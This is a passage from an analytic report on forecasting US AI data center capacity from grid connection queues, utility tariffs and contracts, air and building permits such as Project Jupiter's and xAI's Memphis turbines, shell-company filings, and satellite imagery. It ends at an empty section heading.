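Texas legislators tried to make a place in the queue for grid connection more expensive with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. It requires customers that want 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control a site, and disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state. While legislators were still debating the bill, Rábago told Utility Dive that it was too vague to have much effect. The disclosure rule also doesn't cover a developer's applications in other states.

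The queue more than doubled between November 2025 and June 2026, after the law had passed. But the law left many details to the state's utility commission, which published its draft connection standards only in March 2026. According to Vegas's April presentation, the draft would require customers to control a site and post $50,000 per megawatt in security, only a fifth of it refundable.

For a gigawatt, that comes to $50 million. This would deter someone who files dozens of speculative requests, but it is only about 0.13% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building and equipping a gigawatt data center, so a developer could reasonably pay it while still far from sure of building.

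On June 18, 2026, Texas regulators approved a new way of handling connection requests, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*. ERCOT will study projects in groups, about every six months, and reserve capacity for those that receive an allocation. It is to assign each project in the first group, Batch Zero, a number of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032.

Vegas's July presentation shows how many projects met the entry conditions. By July 28 the queue held 688 projects totaling about 498 GW:

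- 315 projects (274 GW) had no qualifying study.
- 47 projects (20 GW) had a study but had not sent ERCOT the required computer model of how their equipment would behave on the grid.
- 326 projects (about 205 GW) were eligible. Of that capacity, 65 GW already had sufficient studies, 114 GW needed an allocation in the new study, and ERCOT had yet to classify 25 GW.

The 205 GW figure is better than the 498 GW one, but it is still 2.4 times the state's record demand. Much of the 205 GW will probably go unbuilt, or at least open much later than its developers say.

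ERCOT also planned to ask a sample of applicants for equipment purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with end users. Outsiders rarely see these documents. A total that ERCOT had checked against them would be a much stronger indicator than anything it has published so far.

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a broader check, telling ERCOT and the utility commission to audit every data center in the connection process before approving any more. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that companies must disclose who owns and controls each project and how far they have got with their own power supply. ERCOT must deny a connection to any project that doesn't comply. The disclosures could also help governments verify who runs large computing sites.

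ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). As of August, the Batch Zero results were still due by April 9, 2027. Until then, analysts will need to interpret any fall in the queue carefully, because the audit could remove a project whose developer missed a form, and that project might come back in a later batch.

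### AEP Ohio's test of 30 gigawatts

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, provides the best available evidence of what happens when requests start to cost money. In March 2023 it stopped accepting new data centers because its network was short of capacity. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that 50 customers asked about roughly 30 GW during the moratorium. AEP Ohio's existing customers together peak at 8 to 10.5 GW.

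In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator (PUCO, 2025) ordered AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium and introduce a special tariff for data centers. AEP Ohio then asked the same customers for progressively larger commitments. *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* (New Project Media) gives the results.

| Stage | What the customer had to do | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Express interest | Over 30,000 MW |
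| Load study | Control a specific site, give a schedule and pay a fee | 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites |
| Contract | Accept minimum bills, collateral and exit terms | 5,642 MW |

About 43% of the load remained after each step, and 19% remained after both. The first result is surprising because the study fee was only $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size, which is trivial for anyone planning a data center worth billions. Customers also had to own, lease or hold an option on the land, and this requirement may have removed more of the 17 GW than the fee did. Other developers had probably found power elsewhere while they waited.

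Signing a power contract required much more of a customer than requesting a grid connection. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers and expansions of at least 25 MW. Contracts under the tariff cover a ramp period of up to four years, during which the customer's load grows, plus another eight years. Contract capacity must be at least 50% of the full amount in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth.

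Customers pay for most of that capacity whether they use it or not. The minimum billing demand is 85% of contract capacity for sites larger than about 117 MW, and somewhat less for smaller ones. A site that contracts for 500 MW pays for at least 212.5 MW in the first year of its ramp and at least 425 MW from the fifth year on. A site that has recently drawn more than its contract minimum can be billed for more, based on 85% of its highest monthly demand over the previous 11 months.

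A customer must also post collateral equal to half the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has both high credit ratings and cash of more than ten times the collateral. For the 500 MW site with a four-year ramp, the collateral would equal almost five and a half years of minimum charges once the site reaches full size. A large technology company may avoid this requirement, but it usually applies to independent developers without a rich tenant, who are the applicants most likely to be speculating.

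A customer saves little by leaving the contract early. It can leave by paying a fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges, but only after the fifth year following the ramp. With a four-year ramp, the earliest exit is at the end of year nine, when 36 months of the contract remain. Under a separate agreement, the customer must repay all of the utility's construction costs if it cancels before the connection date or delays by more than 12 months.

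AEP Ohio also barred customers from reselling capacity. Customers can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of their capacity to another data center, but both parties must attest that they exchanged no money beyond the costs of the transfer. This brings R in the earlier inequality close to zero.

#### The manufacturers' objection

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for grid costs through their bills, says the tariff has revealed AEP's own exaggeration. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, said the 30 GW was a claim AEP made to the media and never a forecast it used for planning, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. He argued that a smaller total of contracts had not changed what AEP was telling PJM, the regional grid operator.

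AEP's submission to PJM in September 2024 partly supports him. AEP Ohio had about 35 GW of requests at the time, but AEP counted only customers who controlled land and were ready to sign, according to a summary PJM published. AEP then reduced their requests to 60%, the share Ohio customers then had to pay for. This left 6.7 GW of unsigned load in Ohio, well below 30 GW.

That smaller figure also looks too high so far. Customers later signed for 5,642 MW, which at the same 60% would count as 3.4 GW, half of what AEP had assumed.

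The manufacturers claim that the newer forecast is still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. They say AEP treats the 85% minimum bill as guaranteed demand. Counting 85% instead of 60% of the 13 GW of study requests would add about 3.3 GW. The objection is sound in principle, because a minimum bill guarantees the utility's revenue but doesn't require the customer to use any electricity.

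Neither side is neutral. Utilities profit from the infrastructure they build, as Powell and colleagues note, so AEP can gain from a high forecast. The manufacturers' energy group had backed a rival settlement alongside Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the association is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court.

#### Did the tariff remove real projects?

Prabhakar, in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, a brief for the Buckeye Institute think tank, argues that the tariff drives away genuine customers. Data centers can choose between states, so he thinks high fixed charges will push them to other states or lead them to generate their own power. He says an on-site gas turbine takes 12 to 18 months, compared with four to five years for a connection to AEP's grid. If he is right, much of the load that disappeared was real, and part of it will appear where AEP can't count it.

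His own comparison with Indiana weakens the argument somewhat. AEP's subsidiary there has an 80% minimum, only five points lower, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed settlement agreements for major projects in its territory. Such terms evidently don't deter the largest companies, though they may well deter smaller developers that have to raise the collateral.

AEP Ohio had already explained the drop differently. In a press release quoted by the Marietta Times, it said that "more speculative or uncertain data center projects did not sign contracts," which was the purpose of the tariff. It also said that accurate estimates help it avoid building lines at other customers' expense for projects that never arrive. But a refusal to sign does not show whether the project was speculative or its developer found a better offer. Telling these apart would require checking how much of the 7.4 GW whose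 developers paid for a study but did not sign later opened elsewhere.

A forecast of national computing capacity should exclude a speculative project but still count a real one that has moved to Indiana. The 19% survival rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how much of a queue that is cheap to join will turn into local contracts, but it may understate how much will get built somewhere.

AEP's contracted large loads across all its states had risen by 22% to 84 GW by October 2026, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026), mainly because of a single 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. That contract covers nearly twice as much power as all the agreements in the February count of 5,642 MW, and about as much as AEP Ohio's peak demand.

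At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, building and equipping the site would cost about $395 billion if all 10.4 GW went to computers, and roughly $300 billion if the 10.4 GW also covers cooling and electrical losses. A forecaster should give a contract of that size its own probability and a long schedule, rather than count it as 20 ordinary projects. Ohio's terms are also still changing. Regulators ordered additional protections for other customers in August, according to Ford (2026), *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*.

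### What a signed power contract promises

News reports use "signed" for agreements of very different strength. Under AEP's letters of agreement, a customer promises to cover the engineering and construction costs of its connection. An electric service agreement is a stronger commitment, in which the utility agrees to supply the customer, and the customer usually has to pay for a minimum amount of power over several years. When AEP asked PJM to add 8.1 GW to its forecast to 2029, customers accounting for over 7 GW had signed service agreements, while the rest had signed only the letters and were still negotiating.

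AEP Ohio had signed data center service agreements for 12,219 MW before its new tariff, and the total was 17,861 MW in February 2026. The older contracts make up two thirds of that total. AEP Ohio has exempted their customers from the new terms for now, though a pending rate case could change that. An analyst who assumes all 17,861 MW passed the same financial test will be overconfident.

The minimum bill determines how far a contract can exceed a customer's plans before the excess costs money. A company that expects its site to peak at 425 MW could contract for 500 MW under an 85% minimum, or 708 MW under a 60% minimum, without being billed for more than its expected peak. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data center region, proposed a 60% minimum in 2025, and Appalachian Power proposed 80%. A gigawatt signed under Dominion's proposal would be weaker evidence of planned demand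 than a gigawatt signed in Ohio under the 85% minimum.

Contracts are also better evidence of a site's eventual size than of its capacity in any particular year. For example, a customer that signs a 1 GW agreement in 2026 for a connection in 2029 may not need the whole gigawatt until 2033 if it uses the full four-year ramp. A forecast that counts all of it in 2029 could be too high by half a gigawatt or more, even if nobody breaks the contract.

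The connection date can also slip. AEP Ohio gives only a "good faith estimate" of when it will supply a site, and if the lines aren't ready, the customer can ask the regulator to adjust the length of the contract. The utility expects its nearly 18 GW of contracted load to come online by 2035, and much of it is therefore a poor indicator of AI training in the next two or three years.

#### Power purchase agreements

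Technology companies also sign power purchase agreements, in which a buyer agrees to pay for a power plant's output, often for 10 to 20 years. These agreements are usually a poor guide to when and where new computing capacity will open, although they attract a lot of attention because they name the plant, its size and the buyer.

Many of the plants named in signed power contracts already exist. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of Constellation's Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, about 1.1 GW, for 20 years from 2027. Clinton had been running since the 1980s, so the agreement helped keep it open but added very little supply. The agreement also did not mean that Meta was about to open a gigawatt data center nearby, because a company can buy power to match the consumption of data centers it has run for years, often to meet a climate target.

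Other agreements depend on plants that will start later. In September 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. Constellation, the reactor's owner, expected at the time to restart it in 2028. Companies can announce contracts like this years before the plant produces electricity, and delays at the plant don't necessarily delay the buyer's data centers, which can draw on the rest of the grid.

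Adding the megawatts in purchase agreements to those in service agreements counts much of the same demand twice, because a data center on the public grid normally needs a connection and local service even if its owner has bought all the output of a distant plant. The two figures also aren't directly comparable. A 1 GW solar farm might produce a quarter of its capacity on average, while AEP reports that large data centers draw up to 95% of their peak demand on average. A purchase agreement is more informative when the plant will be next to a named data center and supply it directly.

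### Utility load forecasts

Utilities forecast load from contracts, requests and their own judgment, and use the forecasts to decide what to build. They differ in how they count data centers. Powell and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Electric Power Research Institute in which 10 of 24 utilities included requests at full size, eight reduced them and six left them out. Adding up these forecasts therefore mixes three methods, and it can count one data center twice if two utilities include the same developer's request.

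Even the utilities with the longest queues don't expect all the requested demand to materialize. According to Utility Dive's account of the survey, ten utilities had requests equal to at least half of their existing peak demand, but none of them expected data centers to make up more than 35% of its peak five years later.

AEP included some projects without contracts in its 2024 forecast because it couldn't sign customers in Ohio until it had more transmission capacity, and it couldn't justify building that capacity until it had signed customers. This approach makes sense for a utility that must start building lines years ahead, but anyone using the forecast to predict AI capacity should separate the signed load from the rest. AEP's forecast additions more than doubled between 2029 and 2030, from 8.1 to 17.9 GW, largely because 2030 was the first year with unsigned load.

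Demand forecasts based mostly on connection requests can be unreliable. ERCOT's preliminary forecast from April 2026 put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, more than four times the record, with large loads accounting for over 250,000 MW. The Texas Tribune reports that ERCOT itself says the forecast is wrong.

After 2026, a new state rule will limit the large loads in ERCOT's forecast to those with signed connection agreements that meet the commission's standards. A much lower forecast in 2027 could therefore reflect the new rule more than any change in developers' plans. An analyst comparing the 2026 and 2027 forecasts would need to apply the same rule to both.

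Utilities have also overestimated demand in the past. A 2018 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of 12 utilities in the western United States found that most of their forecasts from the mid-2000s were too high. That is a reason for caution, but those forecasts dealt mostly with homes and ordinary businesses. Demand then stayed roughly flat for over a decade before rising quickly with AI, so the old errors can't be used to calculate how much to discount current forecasts.

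A sensible forecast for the next few years starts with the power in signed service agreements, phased in on their ramp schedules, and adds a small allowance for unsigned projects that control land. Earlier-stage requests are more useful for showing where developers hope to build. If many suddenly appear around a town with spare transmission capacity, they may be worth checking against land records, even if most of the requested load will never materialize.

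### Sites that supply their own power

Queues can also miss data centers that get built, because some companies supply their own electricity instead of waiting for the grid. xAI had 35 gas turbines at its Memphis site, according to a lawsuit an environmental group filed in April 2025. That month, the turbine maker GE Vernova said data centers accounted for about a third of its 21 GW of reservations.

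Counts of grid connection requests miss sites that never connect to the grid. They include sites that run on turbines until the grid connection arrives, but the requested connection date is later than the date those sites start running AI workloads. For example, a campus with a requested connection date of 2030 may have been used to train models on turbine power since 2027.

Some sites permanently use both grid power and their own generation. A 1 GW campus with 700 MW of reliable generation might ask the utility for only 300 MW, so an analyst relying on the request would miss most of its computers. AEP Ohio allows such arrangements if the customer can instantly cut its consumption when its own plant fails. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a cautious customer may request the full gigawatt as backup and rarely use it.

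Texas rules may encourage more companies to build new power plants. Under Senate Bill 6, regulators can restrict a data center that wants to draw power from an existing plant next door, because ERCOT may need that plant for other customers in an emergency. According to Vegas's July presentation, a new generator built together with a data center would not face the same restriction.

These omissions are unlikely to be random, because the companies most willing to pay extra for their own turbines are those in the greatest hurry, including developers of frontier models. A national queue can therefore include hundreds of gigawatts of projects that nobody will build and still omit one of the few sites that will train a leading model next year. However, on-site gas turbines need air permits even if their owners don't request a grid connection.

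## Building and air quality permits

Applications for building and air permits describe a particular site, often with drawings and a list of equipment, so they are much more useful than a grid queue total for studying one campus. But developers write them to win approval, and the numbers in them often reflect what the rules allow more than what the developer expects.

### What a developer has to file

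Requirements differ between states and counties, but a large American project usually needs most of these documents.

| Document | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning application and site plan | Boundaries, number and position of buildings, substations | Often covers the largest campus the developer might ever want |
| Building permit | Floor plans, floor area, contractor, declared cost | May cover only one building or phase |
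| Water permit | Cooling method, peak water use | Says little about sites that recirculate their cooling water |
| Air permit | Number, rating and fuel of generators and turbines | May list machines that nobody has ordered |
| Tax abatement agreement | Promised investment, deadlines, sometimes the parent company | Amounts are often legal limits, not spending plans |

Air permit applications are often the most detailed permit documents. Epoch AI finds that many include blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the facility's owner. Water permits can be just as precise for sites that evaporate water. One for Google's Omaha data center gives the flow through its cooling towers. Water permits are less helpful for the newest campuses. According to Epoch AI, at least six of the seven Stargate sites use closed-loop cooling, which evaporates no water.

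Some records include a schedule. Texas requires developers to register most commercial buildings for an accessibility review, and it publishes the floor area, estimated cost and expected dates. In April 2026, Epoch AI used regulatory filings to estimate that the first building at the Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, would be delivered in October. Developers supply these dates themselves and aren't fined for missing them. A city issues a certificate of occupancy only when a building is ready for use, so the certificate is much better evidence but gives little advance notice.

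Missing approvals can also signal that a project will be late. Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025 and said that its first 50 MW would be running by the third quarter of 2026. In the SemiAnalysis post *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) considered that date unrealistic from the start because the project still lacked many approvals. The county approved the project only in April 2026, and construction of the building's shell had not begun by June.

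Tax agreements can make a project look larger than it is. In September 2025, Doña Ana County in New Mexico approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of facility power typically costs $30 billion to build and equip, so the 2.2 GW it expects there would cost about $66 billion. The $165 billion is a ceiling on the investment that can get the tax break over many years, and it may cover several generations of chips.

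### From backup generators to facility power

If a site's backup diesel generators can carry its whole load, their total rating gives an estimate of its facility power:

facility power = number of generators × rating × (1 − spare share) ÷ share of load backed up

Suppose a permit lists 60 generators of 3 MW each, or 180 MW in total. If they cover the full load and none is a spare, the facility power is 180 MW. If one in six is a spare, it is 150 MW. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 107 to 150 MW for the computers, a fairly narrow range for an estimate that may be available before construction starts.

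The estimate depends heavily on the last term in the formula. If the same generators back up only half the load, facility power is 300 to 360 MW. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

Developers have good reasons to install less backup power for AI training. A training run saves its progress regularly, so a power failure may wipe out some hours of work but doesn't cut off millions of users, as it would at a bank or a search engine. The operator may back up only the cooling pumps, storage and network. A campus with its own power plant can also install extra turbines there instead of diesel generators. An analyst who assumes full backup will therefore tend to underestimate the capacity of the sites that matter most for frontier training.

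### A real permit in numbers

The old method fails badly for West Microgrid, one of the two power plants that developers first proposed for Project Jupiter. The plant's legal notice lists only two diesel generators (New Mexico Environment Department, 2026). They could have backed up at most a tiny part of a campus this size, so the useful numbers are those for the gas turbines that would have supplied the main power.

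The notice lists 34 turbines of 32.9 MW and 20 of 27.9 MW, for a total of 1,677 MW. But the application, as Knuhtsen and colleagues quote it, describes 34 turbines in total, in some combination of the two models "depending on availability for purchase." These would provide between 949 and 1,119 MW. The smaller count is probably right, since the Albuquerque Journal reports only 41 turbines for both plants together.

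On-site gas plants need 30 to 70% extra capacity, so 34 turbines could serve a load of about 560 to 860 MW, and 54 could serve 990 to 1,290 MW. The discrepancy in turbine counts between the two official documents therefore changes the estimate more than the uncertainty about spare capacity does.

Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 GW for the whole campus is easier to check, and it fits reasonably well with separate estimates from the planned generation and the gas supply. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, put the planned generation for Project Jupiter at nearly 3,000 MW, which by the same method would serve 1.8 to 2.3 GW. A proposed pipeline would deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day (Federal Register, 2026), equivalent to about 4.9 GW of heat. Turbines that turn 35 to 40% of that heat into electricity would produce 1.7 to 2 GW, and fuel cells at 50 to 55% would produce 2.4 to 2.7 GW.

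The phrase about availability suggests that the developer hadn't bought the turbines, or at least not all of them. The state's fee for the application was $32,426, less than the $100,000 that Texas charges for an initial grid study. An air permit application is better evidence than most grid requests because engineers have to design a specific plant, but it doesn't commit anyone to build it.

### The 250-ton threshold

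Federal air pollution rules strongly influence these applications. A new plant usually counts as a "major source" if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The threshold is 100 tons for certain listed types of plant, including large steam power stations, and can be lower still where the air is already polluted. Regulators assume the plant will run at full output all year unless the permit sets enforceable limits.

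Major sources must use the best available pollution controls and model their effect on the surrounding air, and the regulator can take a year to decide once the application is complete. Smaller plants get a quicker review, so developers in a hurry have a strong incentive to stay under the major-source threshold. New Mexico gave itself 90 days for West Microgrid. In its application for the Project Jupiter permits, the company Acoma argued that the major-source rules didn't apply because its type of plant was not on the list and would emit less than 250 tons.

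Diesel backup generators can push a site over the 250-ton threshold. A 3 MW generator that just meets a common federal limit for large engines, 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour, emits about 19 kilograms an hour. Federal guidance assumes that an emergency generator could run 500 hours a year, which comes to 10.6 US tons, so 24 generators would exceed the threshold. A site with 60 of them could stay below it by accepting a limit of about 195 hours a year for each. Many permits for large data centers restrict generator hours for this reason, so the limits don't indicate how often operators expect blackouts.

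The West Microgrid notice lists estimated emissions of 245 tons a year each for NOx, carbon monoxide and two classes of fine particles. Turbines don't naturally emit these pollutants in equal weights, so the applicant evidently worked backward from the threshold. Analysts therefore can't use these figures to calculate the plant's output.

The threshold also gives developers a reason to split a plant, because two plants at 249 tons each can get the quicker review that a single plant at 498 tons can't. To prevent this, federal rules treat neighboring facilities in the same industry as one source if the same company controls them, but developers and regulators can disagree over what counts as neighboring or as control. A permit just below 250 tons may cover only part of a plant, so it helps to check for other permits nearby.

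### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a campus of four buildings near Santa Teresa, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it for Oracle, whose computers there will serve OpenAI. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the full 2.2 GW campus would be complete in the last quarter of 2028.

In November 2025 Acoma applied for two gas plants, East Microgrid and West Microgrid, with NOx caps of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, state reviewers replied in December that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that both caps were too close to the threshold to enforce. To meet the caps, Acoma would have had to hold East's emissions to 48% of the state's estimate and West's to 64%. Better exhaust treatment might have achieved some of that reduction. Running the turbines less would also have worked, but the applications described plants that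 would operate continuously all year.

Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Albuquerque Journal that dividing the project in two skirted the state's rules. His complaint has some merit, because one company applied for both plants and their combined caps came to almost 499 tons. The state nevertheless accepted the applications as complete on January 22, 2026, and its notice classified West Microgrid as a minor source. The state expected to decide by April 22.

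The applications drew more than 7,000 public comments, and in late March the state's environment secretary ordered a public hearing, Source NM reported. The decision moved to July. On April 27 Oracle withdrew both turbine applications and proposed fuel cells made by Bloom Energy, which produce electricity from gas without burning it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the new plan would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year. Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026) gives a reduction of approximately 92%, which is consistent with 37 tons if the baseline is the two old caps combined. The fuel cells also replaced the diesel generators, so counting backup generators would no longer help estimate the site's power. Epoch AI described the campus as running on two gas microgrids only ten days before Oracle withdrew them.

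#### The pipeline

Switching to fuel cells solved most of the NOx problem, but fuel cells need gas, and the site had no gas pipeline. Transwestern, a pipeline company, had agreed in September 2025 to build one and have it working by August 15, 2026. It applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in January under a quick procedure that authorizes a project automatically if nobody protests in time.

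Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) protested in April because Transwestern had not supplied a required finding from the state's historic preservation office. The company missed the May 13 deadline to provide it, so the application moved to a full review, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026). New Mexico's land office had also refused to let the pipeline cross state land. But the Interior Department cleared a 16-mile stretch across public land after a 14-day environmental review, the Grant County Beat reported.

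On June 10 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later SemiAnalysis published a forecast that the campus would not have power until 2029. It based this on the public FERC records and had already warned its clients. The pipeline delaying the project was estimated to cost $60.2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the campus might cost.

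#### Where the project stood in December 2026

New Mexico's Supreme Court further delayed the air permit in August by halting the process, as Davis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*. The court rejected two challenges in September and let the process resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant.

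A new hearing officer scheduled the public hearing on Project Jupiter's air quality permit for December 7, according to *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December* (Bowling, 2026). In early November, the state and the developers asked to postpone it. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that this was the first time the developers had wanted a delay, and that the buildings already standing on the campus had no power.

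FERC had planned to issue its environmental assessment on September 4 and had given other agencies until December 3 to decide on their own federal approvals. In October, New Mexico's attorney general called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

Oracle's date now looks very unlikely. By June 2027, the developers would need an air permit, which had not reached its hearing by early December, and then gas from a new pipeline of nearly 18 miles. But SemiAnalysis may have moved the project too far back. FERC published its review schedule after that forecast, and it chose an environmental assessment, which is shorter than a full impact statement. If FERC approves the pipeline, Transwestern could use eminent domain to cross state land, which the US Supreme Court allowed for such projects in 2021. Some power in 2028 therefore seems possible,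 unless new lawsuits delay the permit or the pipeline.

Delays like this one may be part of the reason why Oracle's remaining leases now have later expected start dates.

Local opposition has put an unusually large amount of capacity at risk at Project Jupiter. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted at least 12 states with bills to pause data center construction by April 2026, and four Indiana counties that had already enacted pauses. They found no projects beyond an early stage in those places. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the state had less than 5 MW planned. SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending its own optimistic forecasts, but bans plausibly pass most easily where no large project is under way. A moratorium should lower a forecast only if an analyst can name a site it stops.

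### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Permit applications can come late and understate the equipment on site. In Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) began running mobile gas turbines at its first Colossus data center in the summer of 2024, but it did not apply for a permit until January 2025, and then for only 15 turbines. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

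The local health department had held that a turbine needs no permit if it stays in one place for less than 364 days. In July 2025 it approved the application for 15 turbines, with a combined capacity of 247 MW. An analyst who relied on permit records would have found no turbines in 2024. By the spring of 2025, the application would have shown less than 60% of the site's generating capacity.

xAI did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed turbines at a former power plant to supply Colossus 2. By early 2026 it had 27 there. Mississippi regulators treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear in January 2026 that turbines don't escape its permitting rules just because they are portable. In March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the site,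 with about 1.2 GW of capacity.

Regulators in both states approved permanent plants after xAI had been running temporary ones. Other developers may conclude that they don't need to wait for permits, but doing so would be legally risky, and the federal position has since become less favorable.

An unissued permit therefore does not always mean a delay. In New Mexico, the lack of a permit left finished buildings without power, but in Memphis it barely delayed the computers. This is partly because xAI chose industrial sites with gas nearby and could rent turbines delivered on trailers. Project Jupiter could not have done the same without a pipeline. When a permit is late, a forecaster should check whether the site has a gas supply and look for turbines in recent images before pushing back the estimated opening date.

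### Shell companies, code names and missing records

Developers often hide who is behind a project until late in the process, because landowners raise their prices when they learn that the buyer is a company like Google, and competitors can learn a lot from a site plan. Google's data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, was known as Project Zodiac, and the applicant was a company called Hatchworks. xAI's permit in Memphis names CTC Property, and its application in Southaven names MZX Tech.

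The original air permit applications for Project Jupiter listed Acoma as operator and Doña Ana County as owner, according to El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center*, so a search for "Oracle" or "OpenAI" would have missed them. The county probably appears as owner because of the industrial revenue bonds. In such deals, a local government typically holds title to the property and leases it back to the company, which reduces the company's property tax. The federal pipeline notice lists the customer as Green Chile Ventures, which SemiAnalysis thinks is probably an Oracle subsidiary.

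Oracle identified itself as the campus's "proud tenant" in a March 2026 letter urging the state to approve Acoma's permits (Oracle, 2026). Companies often identify themselves when a project runs into opposition, because a famous name can help win support.

When the project switched to fuel cells, the applicant's name changed again, this time to Yucca Growth Infrastructure. The new application's legal notice, which Blackwood attached to a public comment, gives the same Austin office suite as Acoma's. *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application* (Cimino, 2026) describes Yucca as the former Acoma. The state also gave the application a new permit number. An analyst following only the old numbers would have seen two withdrawals and might have recorded the project as canceled. An analyst who found the new application but didn't connect it to the old ones could have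 counted the campus twice.

Shared addresses are one of the best ways to link such companies. Consultants' names and the signatures on applications can also help. Coordinates should be even better, but they can be wrong. The coordinates in the West Microgrid notice are for a point about 30 miles inside Mexico, probably because of a mistyped digit. The same notice correctly places the plant about four miles southwest of Santa Teresa.

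Companies can also keep equipment details secret. Acoma's consultants asked the state to keep the turbine models confidential for 60 days, and El Chuqueño had to obtain the applications through a public records request. *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access* (Buffalo's Fire, December 2025) reported that large portions were still redacted. The state's notice the following January listed both turbine models. In this case secrecy delayed outsiders by about two months, which is short compared with the years a campus takes to build.

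Developers commonly ask mayors, county officials and utilities to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project, so officials may know the identity of the data center's user for a year or more without being able to confirm it. These agreements don't normally override a state's public records law, but many of those laws let agencies withhold trade secrets. The developer still needs an air permit, so the number of generators can be public even when the company's name is not.

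Some local governments don't put their permits online. Epoch AI notes that practices vary across the United States and especially across the world, and that without these documents it can't predict a site's development as far ahead, especially if construction hasn't started. In some places a records request or a visit to the county office may produce the files, but elsewhere cleared ground may be the first public evidence of a new campus.

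## Satellite images as a check on filings

Permits and contracts describe what a developer intends to build, and satellite images show how much of it exists. Analysts use the images to check company announcements, estimate a site's power when its permits are missing or out of date, and notice when work stops. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that the phase would open later than planned.

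Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to see cleared land and the outline of a large building. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and analysts have to buy images that sharp from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. A recent one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts therefore tend to follow a site's progress in free images and buy sharper ones when there is equipment to count.

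### Finding a site and ruling out a warehouse

The search for a data center usually starts with written sources. Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, and learned from another source that some of them were in Madison County. Its researchers looked through satellite images of the county until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

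From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse or factory, with a big footprint and a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, which are narrower boxes in a regular row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which in the United States is usually a gray slab with transformers and cables on it.

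A building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. The lack of a visible substation is weaker evidence that a building isn't a data center, since builders in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations indoors. A substation next to a data center may also serve somebody else. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without some idea of where to look, which matters most for undeclared sites.

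### Dating the work

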